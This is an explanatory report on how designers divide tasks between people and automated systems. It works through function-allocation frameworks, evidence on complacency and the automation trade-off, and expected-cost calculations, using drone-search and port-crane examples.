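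Even drivers who are watching the road may fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable car on a test track for 30 minutes, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although some had been explicitly told about the system's limits. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it. Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem in plants that made operators log instrument readings, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

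Alerts can become stronger as danger increases, for example from a light to a sound and then to automatic braking. But they work only for dangers the machine detects, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system itself stopped working. False alarms also commonly lead people to neglect a system, according to *Humans and Automation*, often because its designers did not consider how rare the danger was.

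Seeing failures during training seems to help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people a computer aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant, and those who had seen it fail in training checked its advice more carefully afterwards. The varying reliability in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect. Nobody would make a real car randomly less reliable to keep its driver alert, and Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed on purpose. Simulators can show operators failures without making the real system less reliable. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

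People can also stay involved by doing part of the job. Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 18 people switch one of three flight tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes, while six others had no automation. Automation improved performance on some of the remaining tasks, and people did no worse when they returned to manual control. But when later asked about small irregularities in the automated task, people reported noticing only 25 to 50 per cent of them, depending on the task. Regular turns at the controls may preserve skill without making people good supervisors while the automation is running. Giving people more of the work also loses some of automation's benefits, a trade-off that researchers have measured across different degrees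 of automation.

In Tempe, a simpler machine might have been a better backup than the operator. The car was a Volvo with a factory-fitted system that could warn of a collision and then brake. That system was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, slightly less than the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review. If the operator did nothing, the system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have avoided the woman in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to solve both technical problems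 and kept Volvo's system on.

Bainbridge had recommended a similar approach for plants. If a failure can become dangerous within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She thought a person could safely shut a process down by hand only if it could run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening.

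## Methods for dividing tasks between people and machines

Human-factors researchers have proposed methods of function allocation, or dividing tasks between people and machines, since 1951. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a review by staff of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) begin by asking whether a machine must do all of a task, for example because people would be too slow, and whether a machine can do all of it. The answer to both questions is seldom yes, so people and machines share most tasks.

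### Fitts's list and the ten levels

The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up the best-known early guide in 1951, for air traffic control.

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light and sound | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
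| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

To use the list, a designer breaks a job into tasks, works out which ability each task mostly needs, and gives the task to the person or the machine, whichever is better at it. In air traffic control, for example, the machine would calculate whether two aircraft's paths will cross, and the controller would decide what to do when a pilot reports smoke.

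Some entries on the list are out of date. Computers now store far more than anyone can remember, and Dickerson and colleagues note that AI matches or outperforms people at some tasks that once seemed to need a person. An updated list would still have a more basic weakness, because it would compare how well people and machines usually perform but not how they fail. A recognition system might on average detect more pedestrians than a person, yet miss, with high confidence, a worker in yellow whom any driver would see.

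The list also gives each task wholly to one side. In 1978, while studying remote control of undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways of sharing a decision. A later version of their scale is roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
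| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important for safety because an operator who has stopped paying attention delays the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6.

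### Four stages with separate levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Setting a level of automation for each stage shows how much useful work a machine can do before anyone makes a decision, which a single level for the whole task would hide. In a hospital, a monitor might collect a patient's readings, software might combine them into a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, and a pump might deliver the drug. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

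A designer can use the model as a procedure:

1. Break the task into functions and assign each one to a stage.
2. Propose a level of automation for each function, given what machines can do.
3. Predict the effects on the people involved, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Change any level that would leave them unable to do their part.
4. Consider how reliable the automation is and what its errors would cost, and adjust the levels again.
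5. Repeat the tests, because a change at one stage alters the work at the others.

The ten levels work best for decisions. For gathering and analysing information, it is usually enough to specify whether the machine sorts the information, highlights part of it, or shows only that part.

### A drone looks for a missing walker

Suppose a walker is missing on a moor on a cold evening. The rescue team has a drone, one operator, and software that recognises people in photographs. The drone will gather information by flying over the moor and taking 3,000 photographs. A person or the software must then analyse them for signs of a person. The decisions are whether to look more closely at a possible sighting, whether to send the ground team, and whether to cross an area off the map. The drone can act by descending, dropping a bag with a blanket and radio, or returning to base.

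The designer first proposes automating everything at level 7. The drone would search the moor, discard photographs without a person in them, and send the ground team to any sighting, while the operator watched.

The first test is the effect on people. At six seconds per photograph, one person would need five hours to look at all 3,000, which is too long to leave someone lying in the cold, so the software has to help. But if it discards photographs, the operator will not know which parts of the moor were in deep shadow, and is unlikely to check after many correct rejections. The team will also lose practice at searching photographs by eye.

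So the designer changes the software to rank the photographs instead of discarding any. The operator looks at the 300 most promising, which takes half an hour, while three volunteers at the base divide up the other 2,700 and finish in an hour and a half. The drone still flies itself, because steering it would take the operator's attention away from the photographs. The operator practises flying by hand on other days.

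The second test concerns reliability and the consequences of errors. Suppose that in trials the top 300 photographs included the missing person nine times out of ten. The volunteers in those trials lay in the open, so the figure may not apply to a walker wrapped in a foil blanket, which hides body heat from a thermal camera. It also doesn't cover conditions the team hasn't thought to test.

The consequences of errors are easier to judge. A needless closer look wastes two minutes of battery, and a needless call-out might send the ground team to the wrong place for an hour. If the team wrongly crosses off the area where the walker is lying, nobody may look there again until it is too late. The danger would be the same whatever caused the software to miss the walker, so the designer can allow for it without listing the causes.

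| Function | Final arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the search pattern | The drone does it | It frees the operator to look at photographs |
| Finding possible people | Software ranks, people look | Nobody has to trust a rejection |
| Taking a closer look | Level 7: the drone acts, then informs | A mistake costs two minutes |
| Sending the ground team | Level 4: software suggests | The team may know of dangers on the route |
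| Crossing off an area | Level 1: people decide without a suggestion | A mistake could be fatal, and people tend to follow wrong advice |
| Dropping the bag | Level 5: the operator approves | The bag could hit someone |
| Returning on a low battery | Level 6: the drone returns unless the operator objects | The operator may prefer to lose the drone and keep the walker in sight |

Another designer might reasonably let the software suggest which areas to cross off, with a warning about shadows. The model includes the factors to weigh but not how much weight to give each one, though researchers have also proposed numerical rules for such choices.

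### Moving uncertain tasks towards the person

Missy Cummings divides tasks between people and machines according to how much uncertainty the tasks involve. She builds on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between behaviour based on skills, rules and knowledge, and adds expertise as a fourth kind.

Keeping the drone level in a breeze is a skill, a rapid cycle of sensing and correcting. Machines do this very well if their sensors are reliable. Returning to base when the battery falls to 30 per cent is a rule, and a machine can follow it if engineers have tested the rule in the conditions the drone will meet. Using a friend's incomplete account to work out where the walker probably went requires knowledge of the moor and of how lost people behave. In Cummings's scheme, a machine can organise this evidence, but a person should interpret it. Expertise lets a veteran rescuer abandon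 the search pattern because the evening resembles one ten years ago, when a walker sheltered in a gully.

A task shifts from the machine towards the person as uncertainty grows, and this can happen during a single flight. If ice forms on a drone's rotors, keeping it level may no longer be routine, and the operator may need to work out why it is drifting.

The scheme is more convincing as a guide to how much evidence designers have about a machine than as a ranking of what machines can do. AI models now handle many problems that require knowledge, but they still fail at some tasks that people find trivial, such as counting loops in a picture. In very uncertain situations, designers have few similar cases in which anyone has checked the machine's performance. People may also do badly in those situations, so designers should compare the two where possible instead of assuming that the human expert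 is right.

*HAIF* (2026) is a framework for teams in which people and AI share work. A manager rates how well defined a task is, how easily someone can check the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that type of task. A table then converts these ratings into a default level of autonomy, from Tier 1 (lowest) to Tier 4 (highest).

Reformatting a list of addresses, for example, is well defined and easy to check. It gets Tier 4 if the AI has a mature record at the task and errors would be easy to correct. A task that is equally well defined and easy to check, and at which the AI has an equally mature record, gets only Tier 2 if an error could cause legal, financial or physical harm. A task that is poorly defined or hard to check gets Tier 1, and the AI's role is restricted if errors would be serious. An AI that is new to a type of task starts as unproven, however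 good its record at other work, and can advance only through results at lower tiers.

The limit on tasks with serious consequences helps protect against unforeseen failures because it applies even to an AI with an excellent record. The framework also rates how easily people can check a task, which Fitts's list does not. A manager who gives an AI a task that nobody can check has no good way of discovering that the choice was a mistake. But the framework rates whole tasks, so a team that wanted AI to analyse evidence and a person to make the decision would first have to split the work into two tasks.

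### The trade-off between routine work and recovery

A machine has a higher degree of automation when it works at a higher level within a stage or takes on later stages. For example, software that recommends sending the ground team is more automated than software that only points out a possible walker. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

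Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes in a usable form, so the researchers compared rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, treating performances as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree.

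Three degrees of automation give three pairs to compare. If performance is better under the more automated condition in all three pairs, tau is +1. If it is better in two and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. If it is worse in all three, tau is −1.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
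| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

Workload tended to fall as automation increased, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which the other three results met.

The losses were steepest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers suggest that people keep a better grasp of the situation if they choose the actions themselves. They advise keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they might have to take over. This supports letting the drone's operator decide whether to call out the ground team, even if the software's suggestions are usually right.

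However, only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same research team conducted both. The −0.90 figure is therefore much less reliable than it looks. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) provides some independent support. In its experiment, a computer found and identified targets, and either the pilot or the computer controlled the release of weapons. People responded faster on a separate monitoring task when the pilot controlled the release.

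The rankings also do not measure the size of the gains and losses. A tau of +1 could mean that automation made routine work twice as fast or only slightly faster, so a designer cannot find the best degree of automation by subtracting one average from another. The meta-analysis found no degree that avoided the trade-off, although earlier researchers had suggested that a medium degree might be best. It could not establish whether the losses grow steadily or suddenly as the degree of automation increases.

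### Experienced crews in control rooms

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments, and most tasks were much simpler than running a power station. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off in a full simulator of a nuclear plant. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on how crews handled failures.

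Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the computer support itself fails. In the simulation, a valve in the plant failed but the support kept working, and more support might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The measure of situation awareness also had a weakness. Crews rated which readings were important, but a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

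Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a real difference in how they handled failures. Consistent with the lumberjack effect, operators rated it harder to stay involved and cooperate with the automation as its degree increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

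The reply is convincing about what this experiment could test, but Jamieson and Skraaning had other evidence. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four control-room studies, including the one behind their later paper. In a 2009 study, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and crews stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant, examined 17 probable cases, and concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In another study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people dealt with failures, though most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed crews.

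They also picked out four experiments from the meta-analysis that used more realistic work or professional participants. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another, and made no clear difference in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found a change.

Results from other complex tasks are mixed. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that people in a complex control task reported less workload with more automation, even during disruptions. They also performed most consistently with the highest level of automation. These results do not contradict the lumberjack effect, because a disruption is not a failure of the automation.

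The evidence for the trade-off is thus fairly good for novices doing simple tasks but unsettled for experienced crews. Training could protect crews, or their simulators may not yet have included the failures that would reveal the problem. A designer can answer the question for a particular system by switching off its automation without warning in a simulator and measuring how well its actual operators recover. This test covers only the failures someone thought to simulate, but a sudden loss of all support may reasonably stand in for some others.

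### Objections to fixed divisions

Jamieson and Skraaning also distrusted levels of automation because they could not find a reliable way to assign them. In a 1998 control-room study, experts had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. The two researchers tried to check these classifications by counting the automatic devices involved, timing their activity, and comparing it with the work people did by hand. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they chose. If nobody can reliably measure a plant's degree of automation, a rule about which degree is best will be hard to apply.

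Bradshaw and colleagues object that a mission contains many functions, some simultaneous, and that the best division of work may differ between functions and change from one minute to the next. They cite a U.S. Defense Science Board task force, which recommended that the military stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. The four-stage model addresses part of this criticism by giving each function its own level, but the designer still fixes those levels in advance.

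A stronger objection is that automating a task changes the work that remains. David Woods, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, had made this argument with Sidney Dekker in a 2002 critique of lists like Fitts's. Bradshaw and colleagues use the term "substitution myth" for the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave everything else the same.

The search for the walker shows how this happens. Before the team had ranking software, the operator looked at photographs as they arrived and would have noticed the lens fogging. With the software, the operator sees the most promising photographs, which are likely to be the clearest, and may not notice that the others are getting worse. The operator also has to judge whether the ranking makes sense and explain it to the volunteers. None of these jobs was on the designer's original list of functions.

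The critics propose designing for interdependence instead, the ways people and machines rely on one another. Matthew Johnson, another of Bradshaw's co-authors, helped develop this idea into a method called coactive design. For each part of a task, the designer considers who could do it alone, who could help, and what each would need from the other. People must be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it.

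For the drone, this leads to features that a division of tasks might omit. The software could mark on a map where the photographs were too dark or blurred to use. The drone could show its next ten minutes of flight. The operator could draw a line along a stream where the walker might have gone, and the drone would search there first. These features help with some failures that nobody listed, because a person can see that part of the map is missing without knowing what went wrong with the camera.

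Coactive design takes more work because the number of possible relationships grows much faster than the number of tasks. It also cannot guarantee that people will use what they see. Even operators who can see everything the machine does still have to monitor it, and people do this poorly when the machine is reliable.

Another alternative is to measure automation and human control on separate scales. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) explains the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's view that more automation need not mean less human control, and that designers should often seek high levels of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but its owner chooses what to photograph and can change the settings. This approach works well if a person has time to choose or can set limits beforehand. In an emergency lasting two seconds, however, either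 the person or the machine has to act, so designers cannot provide high levels of both.

Levels of automation have remained in use despite these criticisms. Dickerson and colleagues screened 8,729 publications and found 123, mostly from after 1983, that were relevant to function allocation in nuclear plants. Of those, 112 discussed levels of automation. About 39 per cent of the 123 used only descriptive criteria, 24 per cent were quantitative and 27 per cent combined the two. Methods did not become significantly more quantitative over time. The review left out research on driving, so these shares may not hold there. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan himself came to think that making function allocation a science "may be an unachievable objective". He expected designers to keep relying on experience and trial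 and error.

### Changing the division during the work

Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, attributes many of automation's unexpected drawbacks to designers who fix its type and level in advance. Alternatively, the division of tasks can change while people work. Either the system changes it in response to conditions such as the operator's workload (adaptive automation), or the operator changes it (adaptable automation).

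Dickerson and colleagues describe an adaptive method for a person and a robot who assemble devices together. An algorithm first divides the tasks by how demanding they are. The system then monitors the person, and if they slow down or make too many mistakes, the robot takes on more tasks until performance improves, then gives them back. A system can also give a bored operator more to do, to keep them alert and in practice.

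This could reduce the skill loss that Bainbridge described, but the system may misinterpret the person's behaviour. An operator might slow down because a photograph is hard to interpret. If the software responded by taking over the analysis, it would remove the person just when their judgement was most useful. The operator also has to keep track of who is doing what after each change. A designer could reduce both problems by limiting changes to functions where errors do little harm and by announcing each change clearly.

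Adaptable automation avoids unwanted changes by letting the operator decide when to hand over tasks, but the operator may be too busy to do so when help would be most valuable. In the drone search, the team could agree beforehand that if three possible sightings arrive at once, the volunteers take over the photographs while the operator deals with the sightings. The handover would then take the operator almost no effort during the search.

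Neither approach has settled guidance for high-risk work. Dickerson and colleagues cite an assessment of the American nuclear regulator's guidance that found the guidance adequate for reviewing how operators monitor adaptive automation and detect its failures, but not for reviewing what should trigger a change or how operators' roles shift afterwards.

Sometimes designers can rely on physics to perform a function instead of assigning it to people or automation. In many reactors, the nuclear reaction slows as the temperature rises, which prevents a runaway reaction even if every controller fails and gives operators time to find the cause. A cooling system that relies on gravity or the natural circulation of water needs no pump, although a maintenance worker could still disable it by leaving a valve closed. In October 2024 the regulator proposed rules that would require companies to show how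 they divide safety functions among such physical properties, passive equipment, automation and people. Physical safeguards protect against many unforeseen failures in the other parts, so designers should look for them before dividing the remaining functions between people and machines.

### Counting the skill that people keep

Most allocation methods evaluate a division of tasks by how well people and machines perform together now. In *The generative paradox*, Trifonov and Levit (2026) propose also judging it by what people can still do later without the machine, which they call developmental function allocation. The idea comes from education, but it also applies to people who operate automated machines.

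Trifonov and Levit cite several experiments in which people's good results with AI hid weaker performance on their own. In four experiments with 3,562 participants, AI improved people's professional output, but the gains did not consistently last when people later worked alone. In a field experiment, students with unrestricted access to an AI did better at mathematics while they had it and worse without it. A version with limits that teachers helped design largely avoided this loss. Software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library later understood it less well, on average, and were worse at finding faults. But a carefully designed AI tutor produced large gains in physics, so the effect depends on which part of the work the AI does.

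To apply the proposal, a designer first identifies the act that people must remain able to perform. The designer then checks whether people or the machine does the reasoning behind it in normal work, and later tests whether people can still perform it without the machine. Giving the machine incidental work, such as copying figures, need not weaken that ability.

For the rescue team, the act might be finding a person in a photograph. Once a month, the operator and volunteers could search photographs of a training area containing hidden dummies, and see the software's ranking only after making their own choices. If they found 18 of 20 dummies in spring and 12 in autumn, the team would know that they were losing skill under this division of tasks, even if every real search had gone well. In a real search, they should use the ranking from the start. Trifonov and Levit accept that safety and time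 can take priority over practice.

The proposal is new, and its predictions about retained skill still need testing. The experiments it cites mostly studied learners, and experienced operators may lose skills more slowly or recover them faster. The proposal does give organisations something to measure that accident records cannot show, because a team's skill can decline for years before the automation fails and the team needs that skill. Trifonov and Levit also separate skill from authority, since a person who can detect a machine's error may not be allowed to overrule the machine.

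## Calculating when the machine should decide

Designers who use the four-stage model still have to weigh a machine's reliability against the cost of its errors by judgement. For one common task, noticing that something has gone wrong, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a calculation instead. Whoever does the task can miss a real event or raise a false alarm, so the expected cost of each check is

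P(event) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no event) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm.

The designer works this out for the person and for the machine, and gives the task to whichever costs less.

### A crane and its camera

Suppose that before each lift at a port, either the crane operator or a camera system must check that nobody is standing under the load. Somebody is there on one lift in 100. On its own scale, the port rates the harm of lifting anyway at 1,000 on average, because some of those lifts will hurt someone, and the harm of a needless stop at 5.

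| | Misses | False alarms | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total per lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Machine | 5% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The machine has a slightly lower expected loss than the operator because it misses half as many people, although it stops the crane needlessly five times as often. It would lose this advantage if it missed more than about 6 per cent of the people under the load. The operator would also do better if somebody stood under the load on only one lift in 200, because false alarms account for more of the loss when real events are rare. The machine's expected loss would then be 0.75 and the operator's 0.60.

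Health economists make similar comparisons with real costs. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models three uses of AI in British breast screening, where two people now read each scan. In the model, using AI alone saved £160 per woman and replacing one reader saved £31. Adding AI to both readers gave the largest health benefit but cost £73 more per woman. AI alone was the best option when a year of healthy life was valued at £20,000. That value would have to rise to roughly £1.3 million for the extra benefit of keeping one human reader to justify the expense.

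*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* reached a different answer. AI assisting a person was more cost-effective when a year of healthy life was valued at less than 30,000 Singapore dollars, and AI alone became more attractive above about 35,000 to 40,000. False alarms affected the result most, especially for AI alone, because each one leads to more scans and biopsies.

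### Adding a person to check the machine

The port could also have the operator check every lift that the machine has passed. If their errors are independent, the operator will miss only 10 per cent of the people the machine misses, and the share of people who go undetected will fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected cost falls to 0.63 per lift, even though the crane stops needlessly a little more often. But a complacent operator might miss 60 per cent of the people the machine misses, leaving 3 per cent undetected and raising the expected cost to about 0.88 per lift. The check would then be worth having only if the operator's time cost less than 0.11 per lift, compared with 0.36 for an attentive operator.

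*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the optimistic version of this calculation for laboratory hazards. A person who misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI that misses 30 per cent would together miss 6 per cent. The paper accepts that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that hazards the person finds hard to spot are no harder than others for the AI, which is often untrue.

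*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the formulas nuclear engineers have for linked errors. If a person fails at a task with probability *k* when nothing else has gone wrong, the probability of failing after an earlier failure is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence. The usual values of *a* are 5 per cent for low dependence, 14 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for high. An operator who normally misses 10 per cent would then miss 14.5, 23 or 55 per cent. With high dependence, the operator and machine would both miss 2.75 per cent of the people under the load, close to the figure for the complacent operator.

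The engineers who chose those values in 1983 documented no basis for them, and the industry has used them ever since. Yang and Park estimated *a* from students running a simulated reactor, and their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. They had 16 trials or fewer for each pair, and every pair included at least one double failure, so these estimates are rough and may be too high. The formulas also describe two human actions, so they apply only by analogy to a person checking a machine.

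*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) attributes linked errors to a mistaken view of the situation that persists from one action to the next. New information can break the link, but a different crew may not if its members share the same assumptions. An operator who looks at the machine's camera picture with a green "clear" label on it starts from the machine's view of the scene. A window or a camera on the other side of the load would make the check more independent.

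The operator must also check the machine's verdicts, but Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier experiments and found that people check less often as a machine becomes more reliable. In the crane example, only about one "clear" signal in 1,800 is wrong. Designers can adjust the machine's alarm threshold, but *Systems with Human Monitors* shows that the best setting for a machine alone is not the best for a machine and a person together. The port would therefore have to test settings with an operator present.

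### Aids that do more harm than good

In 2007 the psychologists Wickens and Dixon reviewed 16 studies of diagnostic aids, which report what is happening and leave the response to a person. They found that an aid that was right less than about 70 per cent of the time tended to be worse than no aid. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain in *Separation Management* that Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid, according to whether the aid made a statistically significant difference, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent reliability, with an interval of 63 to 77 per cent. In all the studies, people could see the raw data and had learned that the aid made mistakes.

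Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of its significance. Their line crossed from harm to benefit at 65 per cent reliability, but the interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of their 12 studies found any harm, and both came from one research group that used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, the line would not have crossed. The evidence that more reliable aids help more is fairly good, but a 70 per cent threshold is a weak basis for approving or rejecting a particular aid.

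Reliability also depends on which cases one counts. A broken camera that always reported "clear" would be right on 99 per cent of lifts at the port, while the machine in the example is right on only 90 per cent. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The tool was well above the crossing point when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and well below it when they counted none of these pairs. The expected-cost formula avoids the problem because it treats misses and false alarms separately.

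*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* warns that people may continue to depend on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75 per cent, even when they would do better alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines a possible reason, which it calls correlation neglect. Suppose an operator starts from even odds that a blurred shape is a person and, after looking at it, raises them to 4 to 1. The machine analyses the same picture and also reports 4 to 1. If the operator treats this as new evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But the machine has added no new evidence, so the probability should have stayed at 80 per cent.

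*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a later version of this model, in which a weak aid makes people's decisions worse when its information overlaps substantially with theirs, but not when the overlap is small. In the model, a strong enough machine does better alone than with a person who misuses its advice. If the model is right, the reliability an aid needs to avoid doing harm depends on how much information it adds to what people can see for themselves.

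Experimental results are fairly consistent with this. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI, but the AI did better still by itself. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that where people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both, and that the review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

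### When there is no time to ask

A check has no value if its result comes too late. Suppose workers sometimes walk under the load as it comes down, and the machine needs the operator's approval to stop it. Drivers take nearly three seconds on average to respond to a takeover request, and a crane operator may be no faster. If 40 per cent of these events leave too little time to respond, and the operator misses 10 per cent of the others, the effective miss rate is 46 per cent. The expected cost rises from 1.10 to 4.70.

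The machine can safely wait for the operator's approval before the lift, because the load is still on the ground. Waiting is dangerous during the descent, so the machine should be able to stop the crane without approval. A veto also requires enough time for the operator to respond, so a machine that gives the operator one second to object is in practice acting alone.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a mathematical analysis for an aircraft whose engine fails during take-off. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop, and above it the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide, and start to brake. Inagaki's model allowed for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. He compared the expected losses and proved that, in this model, neither the pilot nor the computer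 should always decide. The pilot should have authority far below V1. The computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate, and in between the answer depends on the circumstances.

Inagaki also considered a display that shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", so that pilots would not have to work out what the alert means at their current speed. In experiments with two colleagues, he found that decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

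### Choosing without a known failure rate

All these calculations require failure rates, and developers have none for a learned system in untested conditions. The port may have measured its machine's 5 per cent miss rate in daylight. At night, in fog, or after the supplier retrains the software, the rate could be 2 per cent or 20, and a rise of little more than one percentage point would change the decision. Even in daylight, the port would need records of over 100,000 lifts, including more than 1,000 cases of a person under a load, to tell a 5 per cent miss rate from 6 per cent with confidence.

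A good overall safety record does not show how safe a system is in particular conditions. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that in the IIHS study, a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. The Waymo cars may have done more of their driving at night, but a city considering a night service would want to know their crash rate at night.

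The port's engineers could replace the single rate with a range. Suppose they think the machine misses between 1 and 8 per cent of people at night, while the operator still misses 10 per cent and the false-alarm rates are unchanged. The expected loss per lift is between 0.60 and 1.30 for the machine and 1.10 for the operator. The evidence does not show which is better, and common rules for choosing under uncertainty give different answers.

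| Rule | Operator | Machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost at the middle of the interval | 1.10 | 0.95 | Machine |
| Lowest cost in the worst case | 1.10 | 1.30 | Operator |
| Smallest possible regret | 0.50 | 0.20 | Machine |

Regret means how much more a choice costs than the alternative would have. If the port keeps the operator and the machine would have missed only 1 per cent, the regret is 0.50 per lift. If it chooses the machine and the machine misses 8 per cent, the regret is 0.20. The worst-case rule ignores the first regret, so it favours the option with the narrower range of known results, usually the existing arrangement. That may be sensible for a weapon, where one bad outcome could be intolerable. But all three rules rely on an interval the engineers guessed, and none would help if fog made the machine miss half the people under the load.

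Preferring reversible actions requires less knowledge. The port could let the machine stop the crane but never start it. The machine's worst possible mistake would then be to stop every lift, losing 5 each time, until someone overrode it. If that took 20 lifts, the loss would be 100, whatever had caused the fault. This limit holds only if the operator keeps checking as carefully as before, since a complacent operator might assume a lift is safe because the machine hasn't stopped it. Whether an action is reversible also depends on the setting. A taxi that stops in front of a fire engine can start again, but the crew cannot recover the lost minutes.

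The port can also increase the machine's authority as evidence accumulates. For the first few months, the machine could judge every lift, but only the operator's decision would count. Reviewing the video afterwards would show how often each missed a person and how often both missed the same one, so the port would not have to assume that their misses were independent. The machine might then decide alone in daylight, and later at night. This process is slow when events are rare, and a winter without fog would not show how well the machine or the operator performs in fog.

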